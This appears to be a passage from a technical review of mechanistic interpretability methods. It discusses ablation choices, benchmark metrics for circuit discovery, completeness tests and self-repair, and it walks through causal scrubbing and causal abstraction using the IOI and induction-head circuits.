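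The same ambiguity exists in IOI. Every prompt in the dataset calls for a name, so the information that leads GPT-2 small to predict a name is constant across prompts. Mean ablation leaves this information in place, and the resulting circuit explains only how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation removes it, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Researchers have to choose an ablation based on which behaviour they want to explain, because more experiments can't show which one is correct.

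### Deleting information without adding any

Some ways of removing the same information may still be better than others. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the activation carried about the current prompt, and only this loss measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the information the replacement carries instead. If a head's value on a prompt about Mary is replaced with its value on a sentence about Alice, the model loses information about Mary and also receives some about Alice. The replacement may also be inconsistent with the activations that the researcher left unchanged and push later layers into states that never arose in training.

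Even mean ablation can make a component look more important than it is, by giving later layers a value they never normally see. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the square of its output, which is always 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0 on every prompt, so the square becomes 0 and the component looks important. But replacing the output with a constant 1 would do no harm, because later layers don't use the sign.

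Li and Janson propose using the least harmful constant. For a component A, optimal ablation substitutes

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with A set to a, full model)]

where the average runs over the task's prompts and the loss measures the distance from the full model's output. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage. The proof is short. Any such method, resampling included, amounts to drawing constants from some distribution, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants cause, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest member.

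Li and Janson used IOI to compare the methods on single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. Their "resampling" method takes a value from a random IOI sentence, while their "counterfactual" method takes it from the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
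| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactuals | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation is spoofing. Counterfactual ablation comes close to the optimum because the replacement sentence shares most of its tokens with the original. But the replacement depends on the prompt, so counterfactual ablation doesn't remove all the information about the prompt.

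Optimal ablation doesn't settle the question that X-Proportion raised. Its constants come from the task's prompts, so they can encode whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. In a whole-circuit test, a researcher also fits many constants at once, each chosen to help the circuit succeed. A low loss then shows only that the circuit works with the help of these constants, not that it works alone. The method also requires so much compute that Mueller and colleagues found it intractable for larger models and had to use a less demanding version.

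The choice of replacement can also change how search methods rank. Seth and colleagues scored six methods' circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, in one run each. The circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and a further variant, EAP-GP, all scored a perfect 1.000 when activations outside the circuit were replaced with counterfactual values. With zeros, the same circuits scored 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217, respectively. CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts, ranked fourth with counterfactual values (0.894) and first with zeros (1.000).

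### Scoring a method across many sizes

MIB fixes most of these choices so that researchers can at least compare search methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about object colours, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, and the organisers keep some test prompts private.

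The benchmark also removes the choice of circuit size. A search method submits a ranking of edges or nodes, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1% of the model's edges, the top 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues then plot the normalised score f against the proportion of edges k and compute two areas:

CPR = ∫ f dk

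CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. It suits a researcher looking for the parts that help a model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better. It suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including the effects of parts that work against the right answer. Leaving out such parts, like the negative name movers, can raise CPR but make CMD worse.

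Both measures weight each range of circuit sizes by its width, so they depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with between half and all of the edges account for half of the weight, and circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for one hundredth. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 320 edges, several times the size of the 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for Greater-Than. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 320 edges would score only about 0.01 worse. A CMD close to zero therefore doesn't show that a method finds good small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand.

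In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report results on the private test data, including entries from a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. The table shows some of these results, with CMD before the slash and CPR after it. All methods use counterfactual values unless marked otherwise.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Gemma-2 2B | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
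|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 / – | 0.69 / – | 0.74 / – |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Filtering out edges with unstable signs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.04 / 3.01 | – |
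| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | – | – |

On IOI, the leading methods are nearly tied on CMD and have little room left to improve. Their scores differ more on the science questions. EAP with mean ablation does badly on IOI, but the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual values, so methods that search with the same values have an advantage. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this.

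The CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 is an average over circuit sizes, and the full model scores 1 by definition, so some circuits must recover more than 3.2 times the model's own effect. The CMD of 0.04 can't come from the same circuits, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 would imply a CMD of at least 2.20. The two columns must use different selections of edges, presumably one that favours edges with positive scores and one that ignores the sign. A method can therefore lead on both measures without finding a single circuit that does well on both.

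The competition entries improved on the baselines mainly by combining or cleaning up existing scores. One team resampled the training data and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged three versions of EAP with a learned edge mask and reported the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard at the time. Arad and colleagues list results for this hybrid on only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, so it isn't clear whether it also leads on the other eight. Arora and colleagues later ran RelP on the Llama-3.1 tasks and got the lowest CMD on three of them and the second-lowest on the other two.

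Whether a metric penalises overshoot can change which method scores better. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task, using node circuits made of heads, MLP blocks and the input embedding. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. JuntaLearner had the better CMD, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92 (summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr). Random rankings of edges get a CMD of roughly 0.7, so by this measure MAttr's circuits resemble the model less than random ones do, although edge circuits and node circuits aren't strictly comparable.

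All these numbers measure how well circuits reproduce outputs. *MIB* also includes one check against a known answer, using a transformer trained to perform IOI through a specified circuit. Patching every edge exactly gave one of the best CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02. On the transformer with the known circuit, the same method separated true edges from false ones worse than a random ranking did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples. Such checks are rare because there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out.

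### When the worse circuit gets the better score

When researchers can't check circuits against the truth, they need faithfulness scores that at least rank the better of two candidates higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by giving each circuit a faithfulness score and a behaviour score. The faithfulness score was the negative of the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. The behaviour score was the percentage of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that matched the model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, they instead counted whether the predicted year was valid. They compared only circuits of the same size, and called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower behaviour score had the higher faithfulness score.

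They found circuits with four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges. They ran each method 30 times per task on IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronym prediction, then compared distinct circuits from the same method.

| Method | Misranked under resampling | Average behaviour lost in those pairs | Misranked under mean ablation | Misranked under zero ablation |
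|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs. Changing the metric didn't help much. Under resampling, the overall misranking rate was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with difference in probabilities.

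The behaviour score also comes from an ablated run, so this result doesn't prove that faithfulness often picks the circuit that behaves less like the model. Geng and colleagues measured behaviour by resampling everything outside the circuit, using activations from three other prompts in turn. The resampling column therefore compares two scores from the same kind of experiment. One score depends on the whole output distribution and the other only on the top answer, so they can reasonably disagree. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "the" 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit has a KL divergence of about 0.002 but the wrong top answer, while the second has a divergence of about 0.77 and the right top answer. KL divergence favours the first circuit and the behaviour score favours the second, and it isn't obvious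 that the KL ranking is the wrong one.

The losses under resampling are also small. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacements, one changed answer on most of these tasks moves the behaviour score by a third of a point, so the average losses amount to roughly three to six answers out of 300. A circuit that truly agrees with the model 98% of the time could easily score a point higher or lower on a different 100 prompts. Testing both circuits on the same prompts cancels some of this error, but Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for counting a pair. A fair baseline would be how often behaviour scores from two different sets of prompts rank the same pair of circuits differently.

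Another of their experiments found larger losses. They took the published circuit for each task, rather than searching for one, and swapped some of its parts for parts outside it, keeping the size the same. Under resampling, 4.4% to 7.8% of the resulting pairs were misranked, depending on the task. Across the four tasks, 333 misranked pairs lost at least five points of behaviour. A few borderline answers can't explain losses that large, but these pairs made up under 1% of the roughly 50,000 compared.

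Under zero ablation the results are far worse. For Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4% of the edited pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the faithfulness score came from zero ablation and the behaviour score from resampling, so the result shows that the two ablations rank circuits very differently, as Miller and colleagues' work would suggest. Because the behaviour score already assumes resampling, this comparison can't establish that zero ablation is at fault.

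Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still compute during the test, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. Two circuits may react differently to these altered inputs, and the one less disrupted by them gets the higher faithfulness score. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a behaviour gap of at least half a point and misranking on both sets of prompts. Half came from the four language-model tasks and half from small models with known circuits. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits and checked whether the circuit with the better behaviour score now had the higher faithfulness score.

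It did in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that they had misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of incoming connections, typically the missing inputs to a single component. Each chosen repair also had to work on prompts that were not used to find it.

This is good evidence that the inputs from outside a circuit can decide which of two circuits looks more faithful, but weaker evidence that restoring them reveals the better one. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and needed only one to succeed. The largest restorations put back 80% of the groups, which leaves much less of the model ablated. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would help show whether restoration favors the better circuit. If it overturned those rankings just as often, the 96 reversals would mainly show that close rankings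 are fragile. Geng and colleagues warn that a restored signal may supply information the circuit would never have computed, and they offer restoration as a diagnostic, not a replacement for the faithfulness score.

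## Measuring completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. In a hypothetical model, two heads, A and B, both copy the right name to the output, and later layers need only one copy. The logit difference is 3 if at least one head is working and 0 if neither is. A researcher who has found only A runs it alone, gets a logit difference of 3 and reports a faithfulness of 100%. But when she ablates A in the full model, the logit difference stays at 3 because B still supplies the name. If A were the whole mechanism, ablating it would have reduced the logit difference to 0.

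### Damaging the circuit and the model together

Wang and colleagues designed a completeness criterion to catch this. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. For every subset K of the circuit's nodes, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. Here C \ K is the circuit running alone with K ablated as well, and M \ K is the full model with only K ablated. The circuit and the model therefore have to match when both suffer the same damage, as well as when both are intact. If K is empty, the score is simply the faithfulness gap.

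| Circuit | Ablated set K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A only | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can check every subset of a two-head circuit, but the number of subsets doubles with each added node. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample. They tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads, then ten sets built greedily, choosing heads one at a time to make the score as large as possible.

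Ten random subsets, out of 67 million possible ones, and the whole classes of heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) The best-known circuit in the field therefore fails the strictest test that Wang and colleagues set for it. The high-scoring subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the paper left their interpretation to future work.

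The easier versions of the test are still useful. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it is the more faithful of the two. But knocking out random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, because the model performed much better than the naive circuit after the same knockouts. Adding the other 13 heads closed these gaps, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

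Anyone could pass the completeness test by putting the whole model in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues paired it with a test of minimality. For every node v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other nodes in the circuit for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The set K is there because redundant parts hide each other's contributions. In the circuit of A and B, removing A alone changes nothing. Removing it after B takes the logit difference from 3 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

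In the IOI circuit, K was usually the class of heads that v came from, though some heads needed a more careful choice. With K chosen this way, every node changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original 3.56, or about 0.04. This is a small effect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little. The result is still more conclusive than the one for completeness, because a single suitable K is enough to show that a node matters, while small incompleteness scores can't show that a circuit is complete unless the researcher has tried every subset.

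### Ablating the whole circuit at once

Later papers often use "completeness" for a simpler test, in which researchers ablate the entire circuit and measure how much performance is left. Arora and colleagues define it this way, crediting Wang and colleagues among others:

(m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

At the ideal value of 0, the model without the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated. "Necessity" is a less confusing name for this measure. Its numerator is the incompleteness score for the subset K = C, without the absolute value, so a necessity test makes only one of the many comparisons that Wang and colleagues' criterion requires.

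Ablating A is enough to show that the circuit containing only A is incomplete. The whole logit difference remains, so the circuit scores 1, the worst result. But suppose a third head, S, determines which name the copying heads copy, so that the model needs S and at least one of A and B. The circuit of S and A is 100% faithful. It also gets a perfect necessity score, because B can't work without S and ablating both S and A therefore stops the behaviour completely. Only the subset K = {A} shows that the circuit is incomplete. Without A, the circuit's logit difference is 0, while the model's is still 3. The naive IOI circuit has roughly this structure, with S-inhibition heads and name movers but no backups.

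Whether a search finds B depends on which way the researcher patches. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, removing a signal reveals parts that the model needs jointly, while restoring a signal reveals parts that are each sufficient alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to whole circuits by treating them as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where each input to an ADDER gate contributes its own share of the result. The paper proves which edges each kind of intervention can recover, and which edges the smallest possible circuit needs to score perfectly. It uses "completeness" in the sense of necessity.

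| Gate | Removing signals recovers | Restoring signals recovers | Smallest faithful circuit needs | Smallest circuit that passes necessity needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All edges | Not all edges | All edges | Any one edge |
| OR | Not all edges | All edges | Any one edge | All edges |
| ADDER | All edges | All edges | All edges | All edges |

The OR row shows why incomplete circuits are so easy to produce. A search that removes signals, such as ACDC, keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, which is all the smallest faithful circuit needs. When the researcher then measures faithfulness, the missing edge does not lower the score. Finding both edges requires a search that restores signals, but such a search misses edges that matter only together.

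Methods that score all edges at once have a related problem. Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Query Circuits* that the effect of corrupting two edges together generally isn't the sum of their separate effects. For A and B, the separate effects are both 0, but the joint effect is a loss of 3. Estimating each edge's own effect more accurately wouldn't help, since 0 is already correct.

### Backup heads and self-repair

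A and B are both active in the intact model, but in real models a part can also change what it does after an ablation. Wang and colleagues found this when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the ablated model and found other heads now writing the name to the output.

They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence "backup name movers", though the group is mixed. In the intact model, four of them closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends more to the first mention of the subject, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

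Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation in GPT-2 small. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which favors networks that can work without any particular part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Their result shows that compensation can arise without dropout. They say it also disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

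McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its value from another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it ought to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they might use.

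The later layers made up for the loss in two ways. In the worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more once an earlier attention layer was removed. This is the "Hydra effect" of the title. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the logit of the preferred answer, also pushed it down less when an attention layer stopped promoting that answer. Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

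The balance between them changed with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But almost all of that compensation came from MLP blocks having a weaker effect, so it would be misleading to say another part took over the layer's function.

Ablating a whole attention layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the rest of the model compensates for when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

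They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, the model did better without the head. Some heads had a significant direct effect that was not clearly related to the damage from ablating them.

Part of the repair doesn't involve any other head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, a normalising step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the stream longer. Ablating it makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and amplifies everything that remains. For a head whose output goes straight to the logits, the change is

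Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect had been to raise it. Across models, they estimate LayerNorm's share at around 30%, but describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the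 self-repair. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise value.

Another part of the repair comes from individual neurons that partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 as a result, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. On the tokens where one late head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effect, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of that effect more than 40% of the time. The neurons change from prompt to prompt, however, so a researcher can't simply add a fixed set of them to the circuit. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M got the most repair, Rushing and Nanda found that no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers more than 16% of the time.

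### What a failed ablation means

If ablating a component does little harm, the component may be unimportant, or the model may have compensated for its loss. McGrath and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to withstand the ablation of more important components. If so, a search that ranks components by ablation would underrate some of those that matter most in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair poses a limited danger to circuit discovery. A search only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would usually stand out even if self-repair hid much of their effect. The argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where self-repair is incomplete. It is weaker for circuit studies, which deliberately use narrow sets of prompts, because Rushing and Nanda allow that self-repair may be complete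 on such sets. On the IOI task, removing every name mover head reduced the model's logit difference by 5%.

Self-repair also makes a high incompleteness score harder to interpret. The score compares the ablated circuit with the ablated model, so it includes anything the rest of the model does in response to the ablation. The circuit may have left out a part like B, which was already doing the job, or a backup that starts only after the ablation. Or the ablation may have changed the scale of the residual stream, in which case there may be no missing part to find. Comparing direct effects before and after the ablation helps separate these cases, because B contributes to the answer from the start, while a backup's contribution grows.

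Whether a circuit should include backup heads depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of how the intact model handles an IOI sentence could leave out heads that contribute nothing until others fail. But someone who plans to disable the behaviour needs a circuit that includes them, because removing the name movers alone would leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

The "backup" heads may look like backups only because of the prompts chosen. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads move names on more general text even without ablation. When they gave the backups the same residual stream that the name movers read, the backups also began moving names. They suggest that both groups respond to a shared signal that a name needs moving, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually act on the signal and clear it. Ablating the name movers would then leave the signal in place for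 later heads.

This fits a broader idea Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer acts to reduce its error. They present the hypothesis as speculative and note some evidence against it. For example, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to get repaired, though they describe this observation as anecdotal.

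### Results on other circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned criteria like these into statistical tests of how far a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The tests were applied to six circuits from the research literature. Synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, matched the ideal, which shows that a real circuit can pass. Circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria "to varying degrees". When a discovered circuit falls short, the search may have missed something, or the trained model may have no subgraph as tidy as the ideal.

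Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a test model that shows how faithfulness and necessity can differ in circuits small enough to read. They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. The model's units are therefore known and fairly easy to interpret, although nobody knows its true circuits.

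Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect on that probability and added them to a circuit. They measured faithfulness by setting all the other neurons to zero, and necessity, which they call completeness, by setting the circuit's own neurons to zero. Zero is a less arbitrary replacement in this model than in most, because nearly all its neurons are already at zero on any token. Eleven neurons reproduced 96% of the probability, and zeroing them cut it to a fifth, whereas zeroing eleven random neurons barely changed it.

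They repeated this for 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons per circuit. Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached 95% faithfulness, at a median of 12 neurons. With 20 neurons each, 14 circuits were at least 95% faithful, but only 11 cut the target word's probability at least fivefold when ablated, and only 10 met both criteria. The table shows some of the individual prompts.

| Target word | Neurons needed for 95% faithfulness | Share of probability left after ablating those neurons | Neurons needed for a fivefold cut |
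|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 20% | 11 |
| mirror | 3 | 91% | More than 50 |
| read | 10 | 60% | More than 50 |
| treasure | 12 | 61% | 37 |
| door | 49 | 2% | 27 |
| table | 19 | 1% | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 1% | 3 |

On six of the 15 prompts where the circuit reached 95% faithfulness, removing only the neurons added up to that point would not give a fivefold cut. Korznikov and colleagues see redundant pathways in cases such as "mirror" and "read", where a few neurons can produce the answer but the model can largely produce it without them.

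The opposite was true on nine of the 16 prompts, where breaking the prediction took fewer neurons than reproducing it. Ablating three neurons was enough to stop the model from predicting "cry", but producing the word took 15. We would expect this if the model needs many of its neurons jointly, as in an AND gate. However, the count of nine depends on the two thresholds and could change if they were set differently.

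Using probabilities also exaggerates the redundancy for "mirror". The intact model gives that word a probability of 99.9%, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. Ablating the three neurons lowers the probability to about 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The probability falls by less than a tenth, but the log odds, which are closer to the logit differences used in most circuit studies, fall by about two thirds.

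## Testing what the parts are said to do

A circuit can pass every test described so far even if all its labels are wrong. If Wang and colleagues had switched the names "induction head" and "S-inhibition head", the IOI circuit would be just as faithful, because the results of ablation depend on which heads are in the circuit, not on their labels. To test the labels, researchers use the description of each part to choose which activations to swap and to predict the effect.

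Researchers have two main ways to test what the parts are said to do. In causal scrubbing, they make every swap that should be harmless if the explanation is right and check that the model performs as well as before. In causal abstraction, they make swaps that should change the answer and check that it changes as predicted.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the first method. A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph represents the model's computation, and the other represents steps a person can understand. The mapping assigns each step to the part of the model that supposedly carries it out. Parts of the model with no matching step count as unimportant.

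In their example, a network receives three numbers. Node A supposedly checks whether the first exceeds 3, node B checks the second, and node D combines them into "at least one does". The third number and a further node, C, supposedly don't matter. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). The algorithm makes all such swaps at once, working backwards from the output:

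1. Take an input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should be "true", so pick a random input on which D should also be true, such as (1, 9, 2), to stand in for it.
2. On (1, 9, 2), A should be "false" and B "true". Pick a random input with a first number of 3 or less for A, and another with a second number above 3 for B. Take C from any input.
3. Compute A using the first number from the input chosen for it, and fill in the other two from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping the second number.
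4. Run the rest of the network on the results, and average its performance over many runs.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should survive even though the network is working with pieces of many inputs.

Redwood tried scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its existing explanation was that two heads check that the string starts with "(" and contains equal numbers of each symbol, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. Scrubbing recovered 88% of performance when the hypothesis specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it did this for the third head, and 72% when it did this for all three. The last version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways. The percentages are also fairly generous, because 0% is set at the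 model's loss on shuffled labels, which is higher for a confident model than for one that guesses.

### An induction hypothesis under scrubbing

Redwood's companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests the standard account of induction. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model reads the surname as three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley", and should now predict "ley". On this account, a previous token head in the first layer marks the first "ley" as following "urs", which lets an induction head at the second "urs" attend to that "ley" and copy it to the output.

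Under this hypothesis, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on the previous token head, and its value only on the token being copied. Redwood tested these claims in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, using web text that ended in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave the two induction heads an unrelated text, so the heads had been lowering the loss by 0.053. The table shows how much of that reduction remained when the researchers scrubbed everything the hypothesis treated as irrelevant.

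| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allow the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

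The standard account of induction heads recovers about a third of the heads' contribution. Some of the researchers who first described these heads guessed roughly this figure when Redwood asked them, so they evidently didn't think the account was complete. It seems to describe only one of several routes by which information reaches the heads. Another route, for example, lets them match a run of tokens instead of a single one.

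The fourth row has the highest score, but Redwood preferred the fifth. Leaving four heads unscrubbed makes no claim about what they do, and a hypothesis with fewer claims allows fewer swaps that could hurt performance. As with the completeness test, a hypothesis that includes the whole model passes trivially. A scrubbing score therefore means little unless one knows how specific the hypothesis was. These induction hypotheses are less specific than the one about parentheses, because they specify only where information comes from and don't translate any activation into a concept such as "the nesting depth is negative".

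Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the hypothesis that a component detects one gets the same score as the hypothesis that it detects the other. Like a faithfulness score, causal scrubbing can give too high a score to a hypothesis that omits parts such as the negative name movers. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add whatever details change a hypothesis's score the most, which would expose such omissions.

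In a later comment on the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that researchers should judge work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. He also thinks few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Low scores on a few hypotheses show that convincing diagrams can leave out much of the mechanism, though they don't rule out better hypotheses. Circuits from models trained to have mostly zero weights, which a later section covers, don't fully pass the test either.

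### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the second method. A researcher writes a candidate algorithm as a graph of variables, decides which of the model's internal states should hold each variable, and swaps the value of the same variable in both the algorithm and the model.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. The candidate algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a 1, and adds the carry to the tens. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0, and if the algorithm uses that carry to compute 27 + 64, it gets 81. The researcher runs the model on 27 + 64, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from a run on 18 + 11. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The model agrees with the algorithm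 if it also answers 81, but not if its answer changes to some other number. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two agree.

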